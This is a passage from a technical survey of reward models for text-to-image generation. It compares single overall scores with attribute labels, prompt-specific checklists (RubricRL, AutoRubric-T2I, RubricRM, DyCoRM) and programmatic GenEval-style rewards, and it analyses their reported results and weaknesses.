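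A related attribute can partly substitute for a missing one. When "visually compelling" was unavailable, the second stage put weight on "captivating", but this wasn't enough to prevent the sharp drop.

The ceiling is strict only if the attributes are passed on as plain yes-or-no values. The model here passed on probabilities, and a probability such as 0.63 can carry information beyond the attribute it is named after, which is called leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrates leakage with a dataset in which knowing the concept doesn't help predict the target, yet a bottleneck model predicts the target well from its concept scores. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025), training the stages separately, as Collins and colleagues did, reduces leakage because the first stage never learns from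 the overall label. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) lists another remedy, passing on only yes-or-no values. Leakage can make a reward more accurate, but then the named attributes no longer explain the score.

### Why the first experiment found no benefit

Collins and colleagues suggest four possible reasons for the null result with human ratings: the ratings mixed different uses, PaLI and VQ² did not judge attributes as people do, the bottleneck model was too simple, or attribute labels add nothing to an overall score. Based on the second experiment, they suggest a fifth possible reason, that they had picked the wrong attributes.

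Combining ratings for different uses loses information. One picture of a hedgehog had an average rating of 2 as a phone background, 3 for a presentation and 3.33 on a T-shirt. Its combined score of 2.78 describes none of these well. But both reward models had to predict the same combined scores, so combining the ratings doesn't by itself explain why the fine-grained model did worse. It could explain the result only together with another weakness, for example if the combined score depended on the attributes in a way that a weighted sum can't express.

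Inaccurate attribute labels are a better explanation, since they affect only the fine-grained model. Its first stage learns to reproduce PaLI's labels, and if PaLI labels "captivating" differently from how people would, the second stage uses the wrong quantity. Vision-language models make errors of this kind. *An Evolutionary Agentic Approach for Open-ended Image Quality Perception* (2026) describes a "holistic bias", in which a model scores an image highly on a named attribute because the image looks good overall. The paper measures this bias by taking the images people rated 3 or lower out of 5 on the attribute and counting how many the model rated 4 or higher. Attribute labels with this bias would largely repeat the overall score.

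The second experiment could not test this explanation, because PaLI's answers defined both the attributes and the target, so the attribute labels were correct by construction. Unlike in the first experiment, the researchers knew the relevant attributes and also had perfect labels for them, and the second experiment's success doesn't show which of these mattered. They could have separated the two effects by adding deliberate errors to the attribute labels while keeping the same decision tree.

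The model's simplicity probably doesn't fully explain the result. *Concept Bottleneck Models* found its bottleneck models about as accurate as ordinary networks on the final task, and the same architecture beat the coarse model in the second experiment. Like VisionReward, though, this architecture uses the same attribute weights for every picture, even though chaos may spoil a portrait and improve a carnival scene.

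The fine-grained model fell short of a perfect score even with the correct three attributes, which determined the target exactly. The frozen embeddings may not have contained enough detail about those attributes.

The second experiment shows that attribute labels can add information. It is less certain that they add any to real human ratings, because people may not judge a picture by adding up its attributes.

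The remaining explanation is the choice of attributes. Adding alignment attributes improved the model, which fits this explanation because the quality attributes alone clearly left something out. The list also had nothing on composition or style, but included "funny", which people were unsure about 98.6% of the time. Even so, the reasons the original raters gave do not point to one obvious omission. Dutta and colleagues sorted those reasons into three themes, all of which the twelve attributes touch on: image quality, match with the prompt, and whether the requested objects or text were present. Missing attributes and inaccurate labels both remain plausible explanations, and both may well have contributed. Human attribute labels for the same images would help distinguish between these explanations, but Collins and colleagues left collecting them to future work.

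The study is also limited by its small dataset of fewer than 3,000 training images and by its reward models, which were all small networks of one design. The researchers also did not train an image model. Best-of-n selection chooses among pictures that an unchanged model makes, whereas training can push a model towards pictures unlike any that the reward model has seen.

### Later comparisons

More recent studies are somewhat more favourable to attribute labels, though none repeats this experiment exactly. *Learning What Matters* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model on about 321,000 pairs, with labels drawn from a list of 21 dimensions. The model judges written answers to questions about images, rather than generated images. On VL-RewardBench, a standard test, it picked the better answer 73.1% of the time, almost the same as the best single-score model in the paper's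 comparison (73.0%). Its average across the test's three categories was higher (71.8% compared with 68.8%). The model predicts from each question which three of the 21 dimensions are relevant and how much each should count, rather than using one fixed set of weights, so object counting can matter for one question and safety for another.

The data preparation probably helped the finer labels. Three vision-language models labelled each pair, and the researchers kept it only if all three agreed on the relevant dimensions and the better answer, and that answer matched the original preference. This removed 22% of the collected pairs. The filter was most likely to remove pairs in which the attributes are unclear or conflict with the overall choice, which are the hard cases for a fine-grained reward. The single-score models were also existing ones with their own training data, so the finer labels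 may not explain the difference.

Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preference*, trained the image model itself. Working with painting experts, they defined seven dimensions, such as composition and brushwork, and divided them into 246 pairs of good and bad attributes. An AI agent labelled 10,277 paintings with these attributes. The researchers first fine-tuned a copy of SDXL to take the labels as part of its prompt. At each denoising step, this copy makes one prediction steered towards the good attributes and one towards the bad. A second model learns to move towards the former and away from the latter. To test the effect of label detail, the researchers also reduced the labels to a win or loss on each dimension, and to a single average.

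| Training of SDXL | Bad attributes per image (lower is better) | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.84 | 0.2646 | 0.518 |
| Average of seven dimensions | 5.84 | 0.2649 | 0.519 |
| Win or loss on each dimension | 5.27 | 0.2921 | 0.930 |
| Full attribute labels | 5.18 | 0.3039 | 0.931 |
| Ordinary DPO | 5.79 | 0.2906 | 0.919 |

The table supports a weaker conclusion than Meng and colleagues' claim that performance rises directly with granularity. Training on the average left SDXL's scores almost unchanged, which suggests that this version of the training barely worked and is a poor baseline. Ordinary DPO, which uses only overall preferences, nearly matched the win-or-loss version on the two preference scores. It removed far fewer bad attributes, but the agent that counted those attributes had also labelled the training data. The full labels clearly helped the model do better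 on that agent's list of attributes, but the evidence that people would like the pictures more is much weaker. Going from a win or loss per dimension to all 246 pairs of attributes brought only a small gain on most measures.

Training on too few attributes can lower a model's score, as a result from video generation shows. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) trained a video model on questions about prompt alignment, visual quality and physics. With all three sets, its score on a standard benchmark rose from 52.99 to 55.38. With any one set alone, it fell below 52.99. The experiment did not include a single overall judgement, so it does not show whether attribute labels beat an overall score.

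Splitting up a judgement can also make the judge less accurate. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) had four language models grade written answers either as a whole or claim by claim. On one dataset, grading the whole answer was more accurate for all four models, by 7 to 16 percentage points. It was also more accurate on a second dataset, by smaller margins, but less accurate on a third.

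### Dividing a fixed budget

A direct repeat of the 2024 comparison, with human attribute labels for generated images and a fixed budget, still seems to be missing. There is now some theory, however. Xu, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Coarse Supervision Worth It?*, consider a buyer who can pay for all K attribute scores of an example or for one cheaper overall score. The buyer wants to predict all the attributes, whereas Collins and colleagues wanted to predict the overall score. The overall score is a weighted average of the attributes, plus noise. If the weights w are known, overall scores are worth buying only when

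(c_F σ_F² ‖w‖²) / (c_C σ_C²) > K

Here c_F and c_C are the costs of a full set of attribute scores and of an overall score, and σ_F² and σ_C² are the variances of their noise. The sum of the squared weights, ‖w‖², ranges from 1/K when all attributes have equal weight to 1 when one attribute has all the weight.

With four equally weighted attributes and equal noise, an overall score is worth buying only if it costs less than one-sixteenth as much as the full set of attribute labels. Even an almost free score could save at most a quarter of the budget, because it measures only one combination of the four attributes. If the weights are unknown, the score must be even cheaper to be worth buying.

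The times Collins and colleagues recorded fall well short of this threshold. Eight attributes took 3.5 times as long as one overall judgement, so with equal noise the left-hand side is at most 3.5, when it would have to exceed 8. By this calculation, someone who wants to know how an image does on each attribute should spend the whole budget on attribute labels. The theory assumes linear relationships, and Xu, Jha and colleagues tested it only on synthetic data. It doesn't conflict with the first experiment, because attribute labels can be a poor way to learn an overall preference even if they are better than overall labels for learning about the attributes themselves.

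The same difference appears when labels can be chosen one at a time. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) trained a bottleneck reward model for text on ten attributes, such as helpfulness and truthfulness, with GPT-4o supplying the labels. In each round, the method acquired the attribute labels it expected to reduce the model's uncertainty most. The model learned the attributes faster this way than from randomly chosen labels, but it predicted overall preferences about equally well with either method.

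### Whose attributes?

A developer who doesn't know the relevant attributes could label images for many candidate attributes and keep those that correlate best with overall ratings. Collins and colleagues mention this option but note that it requires overall ratings to begin with. It also assumes that there is one set of attributes to find, whereas in their own example the same person wants a photorealistic owl for a presentation and a less realistic one for a fun T-shirt.

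Dutta and colleagues used a version of Krippendorff's alpha to measure how much ratings depend on an image's use. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Within a single use, agreement between individual raters and the average of the others was 0.347 for phone backgrounds, 0.436 for presentations and 0.447 for T-shirts. Between uses, agreement in average ratings was 0.458 for presentations and T-shirts, but only 0.302 for phone backgrounds and presentations and 0.293 for phone backgrounds and T-shirts.

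Averages are less noisy than one person's ratings, so if the use made no difference, agreement between uses should have been higher than agreement within them. For phone backgrounds it was lower, which suggests that people look for something different in a phone background. But there were only nine raters, and different people rated any given image for each use, so personal taste could also explain some of the gap.

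The low agreement within each use shows that people differ even when they have the same purpose. For the prompt "a t-shirt with Carpe Diem written on it", one rater gave a 2 because of distortion, another gave a 3 because the image matched the prompt, and a third gave a 1 because the words were missing. A model could predict all three attributes correctly and still fail to predict which one a particular person will care about.

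One way to find the attributes is to ask the people concerned. For *LIVS*, Mushkani, Nayak and their colleagues spent two years working with 30 community organizations in Montreal on pictures of public spaces. Participants' reactions produced 634 concepts, which workshops and interviews reduced to six criteria: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity. Groups still applied these criteria differently. For instance, people with mobility difficulties typically gave lower scores for accessibility or safety.

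The researchers then trained SDXL on these judgements with DPO. DPO needs one winner per pair, so they took a majority vote across the criteria. A picture that won on comfort and invitingness therefore beat one that won on safety. In about 2,200 new comparisons, people chose the trained model's picture 32% of the time and the original model's 14%, and were neutral about half the time. The gains were larger for criteria with more labels, such as comfort, than for inclusivity and diversity, where people were more often neutral. The trained model drew clearer walkways and more seating, but did not reliably add ramps, tactile paving or signs in several languages.

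Such workshops are too slow to hold for every new prompt. Some newer reward models generate the criteria instead. *RubricRM* (2026), for example, generates both the criteria and their weights before it scores an image.

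## Criteria written for each prompt

Only one of VisionReward's 61 questions concerns the prompt. A checklist written for a specific prompt consists mainly of questions about what that prompt requests. For "two red cups left of a blue bowl", it would cover the number of cups, both colours and the layout. Researchers first used such checklists to evaluate image models and later turned them into rewards.

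### Questions that depend on other questions

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) set out the basic method in *TIFA*. A language model turns the prompt into questions with known answers, a second model answers them from the image, and the score is the share of correct answers. Yarom, Bitton and colleagues (2023) introduced a similar method, VQ², in *What You See Is What You Read?*, and Collins and colleagues used it to label prompt alignment.

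Both methods can score an image wrongly when an object is missing. "Is the dog green?" has no sensible answer if there is no dog, but the model still has to answer, and it may say yes because the grass is green. *Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023) therefore records which questions depend on which. If the answer to "Is there a dog?" is no, all the other questions about the dog count as failed, whatever the model answered.

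How void questions are treated matters even more in training. Suppose the prompt is "a green dog to the left of a wide river", and the model draws one picture with no dog and another with a brown dog on the wrong side of the river.

| Question | No dog | Brown dog on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a dog? | no | yes |
| Is the dog green? | void | no |
| Is there a river? | yes | yes |
| Is the river wide? | yes | yes |
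| Is the dog left of the river? | void | no |
| Score if void questions count as failed | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Score if void questions are left out | 0.67 | 0.60 |

If the score leaves out void questions, the picture without a dog ranks higher, and training would push the model to omit whatever it draws badly. Counting void questions as failed ranks the pictures correctly, but a picture also loses more points for a missing object when the prompt describes that object in more detail. Here the picture without a dog loses three of the five points.

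### How RubricRL builds its reward

Feng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RubricRL*, used checklists of this kind to train image models. One multimodal model from OpenAI, o4-mini, both writes the checklist and judges the images:

1. It reads the prompt along with a list of eight aspects, such as object counts, attributes, spatial relations, legible text and aesthetic quality. It then writes up to ten criteria, using only the aspects that apply.
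2. It repeats this several times with the aspects in random order, so that those at the top of the list have no lasting advantage. All usable criteria go into a pool.
3. It picks the ten most important criteria from the pool.
4. It looks at each generated image and marks each criterion 1 if the image fully satisfies it and 0 if not.

The reward is the mean of the ten marks:

R = (y_1 + y_2 + … + y_10) / 10

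For the prompt "a white cat playing soccer with a brown dog in a striped sweater", the criteria include exactly one white cat, a sweater with navy and white stripes, a dog that is playing, and a setting that suits a soccer game. The formula is a plain mean, although Feng and colleagues describe the weighting as adapted to the prompt. An aspect counts for more only if more of the ten criteria deal with it. The formula also has no rule for criteria that don't apply, so if the dog is missing, o4-mini decides how to score its sweater.

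For two of their four models, the researchers sampled 16 images per prompt, and scoring these with this reward takes 160 marks. Three passes through 11,000 prompts take about 5.3 million marks. The update then uses only four of the 16 images, some chosen for their high rewards and the rest at random.

### Results on four image models

Feng and colleagues trained two small models that build images token by token, based on the language models Phi3 and Qwen2.5, using GRPO. They trained two diffusion models, Qwen-Image and FLUX.1 Dev, using DiffusionNFT. For comparison, they kept the training method and changed only the reward. These are the overall GenEval scores:

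| Reward used in training | Phi3 | Qwen2.5 | Qwen-Image | FLUX.1 Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.762 | 0.524 | 0.841 | 0.812 |
| CLIPScore (match with the prompt) | 0.809 | 0.567 | 0.852 | 0.852 |
| HPSv2 (overall preference) | 0.804 | 0.556 | 0.794 | 0.802 |
| UnifiedReward (overall preference) | 0.800 | 0.573 | 0.817 | 0.828 |
| X-Omni (several rewards, fixed weights) | 0.808 | 0.557 | 0.854 | 0.833 |
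| RubricRL | 0.847 | 0.601 | 0.909 | 0.897 |

RubricRL scored 0.03 to 0.06 higher than the next best reward for every model. On Qwen-Image, the largest gains were in giving each of two objects its own colour (from 0.68 to 0.83) and in counting (from 0.71 to 0.86). HPSv2 made both diffusion models worse on this benchmark, as one would expect from a reward for overall appeal.

However, GenEval is a favourable test for this reward, because the instructions for picking the ten criteria name GenEval and reserve six or seven of them for what it measures. The remaining criteria cover visual quality and are labelled with the name of the other test benchmark, DPG-Bench, which uses long, detailed prompts. RubricRL also comes first on DPG-Bench for all four models, but by only 0.3 to 1.2 points out of 100. In a separate study with 100 prompts, people chose pictures from models trained with RubricRL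 more often than those from models trained on the other rewards.

The researchers also tested whether selecting images with the same reward could match training with it. They generated eight images per GenEval prompt with the untrained model and kept the four with the highest reward. For Phi3, this raised the GenEval score from 0.762 to 0.793, while training raised it to 0.847. For Qwen2.5, selection reached 0.595 and training reached 0.601. They call this best-of-n, but keeping half of the images is a weak form of selection, and keeping only the top one would probably have narrowed the gap.

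The small Qwen2.5 model did not improve on counting, where its score went from 0.250 to 0.247. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the judge, which miscounts when pictures are poor and objects overlap, as with intertwined bicycles. They give the same explanation for a drop from 84 to 68 in DPG-Bench's "other" category.

Their own tables fit this explanation badly. Selecting with the same judge raised Qwen2.5's counting score to 0.375, so o4-mini's marks did contain useful information about counting. Scores in the "other" category also fell to between 68 and 72 with CLIPScore, HPSv2, UnifiedReward and X-Omni, none of which uses o4-mini. Something about training such a small model probably contributed. One possibility is that counting supplies only one or two of the ten marks, so easier improvements elsewhere determine which images training reinforces.

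### How far ten marks can be trusted

Ten annotators checked 1,000 checklist criteria written for 100 prompts. They found that 98.1% fitted the prompt and 0.95% contained a requirement the prompt did not. The judge's marks matched the human judgement in 94.8% of cases.

That is high for a single mark, but the reward uses ten. If errors were independent, all ten marks would be right with probability

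0.948^10 ≈ 0.59

so about four images in ten would have at least one wrong mark. The errors in one image's total would have a standard deviation of √(10 × 0.948 × 0.052), or about 0.7 marks. For the difference between two images, it would be about 1 mark. When one image satisfies just one more criterion than another, the noise is therefore about as large as the difference that training is supposed to detect.

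Training can still work because random errors average out over thousands of prompts. The errors are also unlikely to be fully independent. A crowded picture may confuse the judge on several criteria at once, so more images would have no errors and a few would have many. An error that affects every image in a group equally does no harm, because it cancels out of the advantages. Errors that consistently favour one kind of picture are the damaging ones, because a model can learn to exploit them.

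The agreement rate also depends on how many criteria the images satisfy. If 90% of the marks should be 1, a judge that always answers 1 is right 90% of the time.

### A better checklist or a better judge?

Each reward in the GenEval comparison has its own judge. CLIPScore uses CLIP, while RubricRL uses a much more capable model that can reason about images, so RubricRL's lead could come from the checklist, the judge, or both.

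Feng and colleagues provide part of the answer. They repeated the Phi3 experiment with weaker judges from the Qwen2.5-VL family of vision-language models.

| Reward for training Phi3 | GenEval |
|---|---|
| Checklist, Qwen2.5-VL 3B as judge | 0.791 |
| Checklist, Qwen2.5-VL 7B as judge | 0.796 |
| CLIPScore | 0.809 |
| Checklist, Qwen2.5-VL 32B as judge | 0.812 |
| Checklist, o4-mini as judge | 0.847 |

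The checklist is practically no better than CLIPScore with the 32-billion-parameter judge and worse with the two smaller ones, so splitting the prompt into criteria is not enough by itself.

Even with a good judge, results also depend on the criteria. When the researchers kept o4-mini as the judge and varied the number of criteria, the GenEval score was 0.787 with four, 0.833 with eight, 0.847 with ten and 0.843 with twelve. With only four criteria, the strongest judge did worse than CLIPScore. However, fewer criteria also cover less, as with the shortened versions of VisionReward's list.

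Separating the two effects would require training the same image model twice, with the same judge giving a single overall score in one run and marking a checklist in the other. *ActReview* (2026) uses a suitable design for training language models to write peer reviews. It compares criteria written for each case with a fixed list for the whole task and with a judge that scores output directly on general dimensions. No equivalent experiment seems to exist for training image models. The closest evidence comes from reward models that predict people's choices.

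### Rules fitted to people's choices

*AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) uses human preferences to choose which criteria to keep. All prompts share one list of criteria, as in VisionReward, but a model writes the list. The judge receives the prompt along with each criterion, so one general criterion can cover different content from prompt to prompt.

The method starts from just 256 pairs of images with a known human choice. Gemini-3-Flash, a multimodal model from Google, explains each choice and extracts rules that could apply to other images. A judge then scores every image on every rule, using the probability that it would answer "yes". The reward is a weighted sum:

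R = w_1 P_1(yes) + w_2 P_2(yes) + … + w_N P_N(yes)

If Δ_ij is the preferred image's score on rule j minus the rejected image's score, for pair i, the weights minimize

loss = −Σ_i log σ( Σ_j w_j Δ_ij ) + λ Σ_j |w_j|

The first part is the logistic regression that VisionReward uses, and the second is a penalty on the size of the weights, which drives the weights of redundant rules to exactly zero. Kao and colleagues keep only rules with positive weights, so satisfying a rule never lowers the score. They then have Gemini write new rules for the pairs that the current list gets wrong, and fit the weights again.

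They tested the same judges with and without these rules on the 1,000 image pairs of a benchmark called MMRB2. The figures are the percentage of human choices predicted correctly, with ties counted as half:

| Judge | One score per image, no rules | Direct comparison, no rules | Weighted rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58.0 | 59.4 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 56.9 | 64.1 | 67.7 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 62.1 | 70.8 | 71.4 |

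The rules add 4.5 to 10.8 points over a single score from the same judge, but much of this gain may come from breaking ties. When Qwen3-VL-8B gave each image a single score, the two scores were equal in 63% of pairs. It was right in about 72% of the remaining pairs, or 26.5% of all pairs. Summing probabilities across the rules almost never produces a tie, so this method would have an advantage even if the rules were no more informative than one overall question.

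Direct comparison gives the judge both images at once, which largely avoids the problem. Over that baseline, the rules add 3.1 and 3.6 points for the two Qwen judges and 0.6 for Gemini. The rules also drew on 256 human choices that the plain judge did not have. The remaining gain from explicit criteria is modest and may shrink as judges improve.

Whether finer scores help depends on how the judge produces them. When Feng and colleagues replaced o4-mini's binary (0 or 1) scores with continuous ones, the GenEval score fell from 0.847 to 0.817. They found that binary scores worked better for criteria with a clear right answer, such as counts.

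Kao and colleagues then trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, using Qwen3-VL-8B to apply the rules. This raised the model's score on the short prompts of TIIF, an instruction-following benchmark, from 65.3 to 71.6. Training with HPSv3, the preference model whose data supplied the 256 pairs, raised it to 68.8. On the short prompts of UniGenBench++, the rules raised the score from 61.0 to 62.7, while HPSv3 lowered it to 58.8.

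These comparisons again involve different judges. The comparison with AutoRule, an earlier method for extracting rules, is fairer because it used the same judge. The newer rules scored higher in all eight comparisons, by 0.4 to 3.7 points. The quality of the criteria therefore seems to matter, although the experiment compared only checklists and did not include a single score.

Thirty people also compared images from four versions of the model on 20 prompts. They chose the version trained on the new rules 44.8% of the time, while chance would give 25%. Because the test used only 20 prompts, the result may not hold for other kinds of pictures.

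### Criteria written with the images in view

The model in *RubricRM* writes its criteria after seeing the prompt and both candidate images. It chooses about four dimensions, gives each a weight, describes what each score from 0 to 4 would mean, and then scores the images. One of its training examples has the prompt "writer creates stories, Overhead shot":

| Dimension | Weight | Image A | Image B |
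|---|---|---|---|
| Camera perspective | 0.4 | 1 | 4 |
| Depiction of the theme | 0.3 | 4 | 2 |
| Structural integrity | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted total | | 1.6 | 2.5 |

Image B wins because its camera angle is correct. With weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, image A would win by 2.6 to 2.2 on the same scores, so the choice of weights can determine which image wins.

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the example rubrics in the training data after being told which image people had preferred, and the researchers discarded any rubric that led to the other image. The examples therefore show how to justify a known choice, and the reasons in them may not be the ones people had.

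The rubrics are also somewhat unstable. The researchers generated five rubrics for each case and measured how similar their dimensions were. Similarity was 0.76 between rubrics for the same case and 0.56 between prompts of different types, so the criteria adapt to the prompt. The weights of matching dimensions differed by 0.10, which is a lot when the average weight is about 0.25.

In its most relevant experiment, *RubricRM* trained the same models on the same image pairs, either with full rubrics or with only the human choice. Training on rubrics gave better predictions on all three text-to-image tests, by 3.3 to 5.1 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 1.9 to 3.9 for the 9-billion-parameter one. The comparison controls for the judge's size and the images, but not for the teacher, because only the rubrics included Gemini's detailed analysis of each picture. A fairer control would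 have had Gemini explain each choice without dividing the explanation into criteria.

In *DyCoRM*, Qian, Jia and colleagues (2026) had people write the criteria. One annotator proposed five criteria for a prompt and a pair of images, and others added, changed or deleted criteria until three annotators in a row were satisfied. Annotators then compared the two images on each criterion and overall. The resulting dataset has 23,378 pairs with 94,572 criteria. The reward model first learns to write such criteria and then learns to compare images on a given criterion.

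Automatic judges scored far below o4-mini's 94.8% when they compared two images on a single criterion. GPT-5 agreed with people 58.8% of the time and Gemini 3.0 Pro 58.4%. DyCoRM, which was trained on such data, reached 69.7%. The scores are lower partly because the task allowed ties as a third answer, but also because the criteria are harder. Choosing the better of two facial expressions is more subjective than checking whether a picture contains exactly one white cat.

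Learning to write criteria only slightly improved DyCoRM's predictions of overall preference. Without the training stage that teaches this, its accuracy fell from 79.1% to 78.5%, a difference of about five of the 822 test pairs. Its accuracy on single criteria fell more, from 69.7% to 67.2%. On four older collections of overall preferences, DyCoRM was about as accurate as the single-score model HPSv3, averaging 75.7% against 75.5%. This fits earlier results from Collins and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, in which attribute labels mainly improved predictions about attributes.

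Another collection, *EvalMuse-40K* (Han, Fan and colleagues, 2024), has human annotations for the separate elements of each prompt. On the part of MMRB2 named after it, Kao and colleagues found that Gemini-3-Flash predicted 69.8% of human choices by direct comparison and 70.7% with their rules. The choices were between whole images, so these results show only indirectly how well a judge can check one element.

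### Checklists in full training runs

Criteria written after seeing the images are hard to use with GRPO because, if each comparison has its own criteria, a score of 0.8 for one image and 0.7 for another may reflect different standards. *RubricRM* avoids a similar problem when it trains its own judge by reinforcement learning. It fixes the rubric for each example so that all the attempts are comparable.

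*WeLM-Image* (2026), the report on an image model from Tencent's WeChat team, applies the same principle to image generation. Before training starts, and without looking at any generated images, the team breaks each prompt into criteria that a judge can check by eye. The judge then checks every image for that prompt against the same criteria. Each criterion has a weight and a label such as "count" or "spatial relation", so the team can see which kinds of criteria the model keeps failing and train on more prompts that include them.

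The judge receives all the images for a prompt together and gives a decision and supporting evidence for each criterion and image. Comparing the images side by side makes small differences easier to detect. An image's marks may therefore depend on which other images are in the group, but this matters little when training uses only differences within the group.

The checklist covers only prompt alignment. Three other reward models score aesthetics, rendered text and visual naturalness. The team normalizes each reward separately, then combines them with weights that depend on the prompt. For example, the text reward counts more for prompts about typography. The team also drops prompts on which the image model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails, because the rewards for those prompts vary too little for the model to learn from them.

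For image editing, the model has a separate reward with its own checklist. Three scores between 0 and 1 measure whether the edit follows the instruction (r_P), whether the rest of the picture is unchanged (r_C), and visual quality (r_Q):

r = r_P (0.4 + 0.4 r_C + 0.2 r_Q)

Suppose the instruction is to replace a cat with a green dog, and the model returns the original photograph. A simple average of the scores would be 0.67, because the picture is unchanged and looks good, but the formula gives 0, because r_P is 0 and multiplies everything else.

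This editing checklist treats void questions differently from *Davidsonian Scene Graph*, in that it deducts no points for a criterion the judge cannot assess. If the cat is gone but no dog has taken its place, the image loses points for the missing dog but not for the dog's colour. An image with a brown dog loses points only for the colour. The checklist correctly ranks the brown dog above the missing dog only if the missing dog carries the larger penalty, which depends on the importance and severity that the checklist and the judge assign.

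*Lens*, Microsoft's report from May 2026, also describes reinforcement learning with structured rubrics, used mainly to remove artifacts and improve composition and physical realism. Its main lesson is that the prompts have to be as varied as the original training data, or the model gets worse on some kinds of input. The team therefore built a set of about 8,000 prompts from a taxonomy of subjects and styles.

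Both reports show that rubric rewards are practical for large models, but the final scores are weak evidence of how much the rubrics helped. WeLM-Image scores 0.851 on GenEval after pretraining, fine-tuning, training with four rewards, and distillation, while the original Qwen-Image scores 0.871 in the same comparison.

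## Attributes that a program can check: objects, counts, colours, positions and text

Writing a checklist and marking it both require a capable model, and either step can go wrong. Prompts built from templates avoid much of this difficulty. A program that fills in a template to produce "a photo of four cups" already has a record of the object and number to check, and an object detector can check them. Similarly, Collins and colleagues knew the relevant attributes in their second experiment because they had built the target from them.

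### How GenEval checks an image

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) uses 553 prompts generated from six templates. The templates cover one object, two different objects, two to four objects of the same kind, an object in a given colour, two objects in a given position, and two objects with a colour each, which researchers call attribute binding. The objects come from the 80 classes of COCO, a collection of labelled photographs used to train most object detectors.

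The check works as follows:

1. A detector outlines every object it recognizes with a confidence above 0.3. For counting prompts the threshold is 0.9, because the detector otherwise reports too many faint duplicates.
2. To check a colour, the program crops the image to the object and paints the background grey. CLIP then picks the best match from captions such as "a photo of a red cup" and "a photo of a blue cup".
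3. To check a position, the program compares the centres of the two objects, which must be a minimum distance apart.

An image passes only if everything is right. The GenEval score is the share of images that pass, averaged over the six skills.

On 1,200 images, this verdict matched human annotators' judgements 83% of the time, while two annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. The colour check could make errors on objects with holes, and the detector could make errors on overlapping objects or clip art.

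### From pass or fail to partial credit

Liu and colleagues turned these checks into the reward for Flow-GRPO. A plain pass or fail would waste every group in which all the images fail, as with the cups and the bowl, so they give partial credit. For counting prompts the reward is

r = 1 − |N_drawn − N_requested| / N_requested

If the prompt specifies four cups, an image with five gets a reward of 0.75 and an image with eight gets 0. For colours and positions, an image gets part of the reward if the number of objects is right and the rest if the colour or position is also right.

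Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, worked through the released code to see what this means in practice. The reward is an average of credits for the separate parts of the prompt. A colour earns credit in proportion to how many of the requested objects have it, but a position is either right or wrong. For "a cup left of an umbrella", the possible rewards are:

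| Image | Reward | Share of the original model's images on position prompts |
|---|---|---|
| One cup and one umbrella, correctly arranged | 1 | 15.7% |
| One cup and one umbrella, in another arrangement | 0.75 | 24.3% |
| One of the objects missing or doubled | 0.33 | 38.3% |
| Two or more counting errors | 0 or less | 21.7% |

A cup slightly too far to the right receives the same 0.75 as a cup on the opposite side of the picture, so the reward does not rise gradually as the image gets closer to the correct layout.

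The amount of partial credit can change which images training reinforces. *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains a model to revise its own images, also gives failing images partial credit, but always less than 0.5. If the prompt asks for four cups, an image with five gets 0.375, compared with 0.75 under Flow-GRPO's reward. Suppose a group has three images, with four, five and eight cups. The mean under Flow-GRPO's reward is 0.58, so the five-cup image scores above average and GRPO would make it more likely. With the 2026 paper's reward, the same image falls below the mean of 0.46, and GRPO would make it less likely.

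Partial credit also makes the average reward a poor guide to how many images are correct. *GuidanceNFT* (2026) uses the same kind of GenEval reward with a different training algorithm. One of its models had an average reward of 0.900, but only 85.5% of its images passed.

Liu and colleagues used a second reward for legible text. Each prompt describes a sign with a quoted text on it, and a text-recognition program reads the finished image. The reward is

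r = max( 1 − N_e / N_ref, 0 )

where N_ref is the number of characters requested and N_e is the edit distance, the smallest number of characters to insert, delete or replace to get from one text to the other. If "Cup Sale" comes out as "Cop Sale", one of seven letters is wrong and the reward is 1 − 1/7, or 0.86. If the sign has only the word "Sale", the reward is 0.57. The code ignores spaces and capitals. It also gives full marks if the requested text appears anywhere in what the program reads, so a sign with "Cup Sale Today" would score 1.

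### Adding noise to the sampler

The fresh noise that Flow-GRPO adds during sampling gives GRPO the step probabilities it needs. It also makes the images in a group more varied, so there are more differences to compare.

By itself, though, the noise would leave each half-finished picture noisier than the pictures the network learned to handle at that stage. Liu and colleagues therefore pair it with a correction. Let v be the predicted direction from image to noise and h the size of the step. The new step is then

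x_(t−h) = x_t − h [ v + (σ_t² / 2t) n ] + σ_t √h ε

n = x_t + (1 − t) v

Here ε is the fresh noise, σ_t sets its strength, and n is the model's current estimate of the noise it started from. Ordinary sampling uses only x_t − hv. The term with n removes some of the old noise to offset the fresh noise. With small enough steps, the half-finished pictures have the same distribution at every stage as under ordinary sampling.

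The noise strength is σ_t = a √(t / (1 − t)), where a is a constant. With a = 0.1, the reward rose slowly. Raising a to 0.7 sped up training, but raising it to 1.0 brought no further benefit. Excessive noise ruined the images, so they all scored zero and the model learned nothing.

During training, the researchers also used 10 denoising steps instead of 40, which made training more than four times faster. Ten-step images have blurred details and shifted colours, but GRPO only compares them with each other. The model still uses 40 steps to generate images after training.

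### A GenEval score of 0.95

Training with GRPO raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95, above GPT-4o's 0.84. Position improved most, from 0.24 to 0.99, followed by counting, from 0.50 to 0.95. With the same reward, GRPO also did better than fine-tuning on the best image of each group or running DPO on the best and worst.

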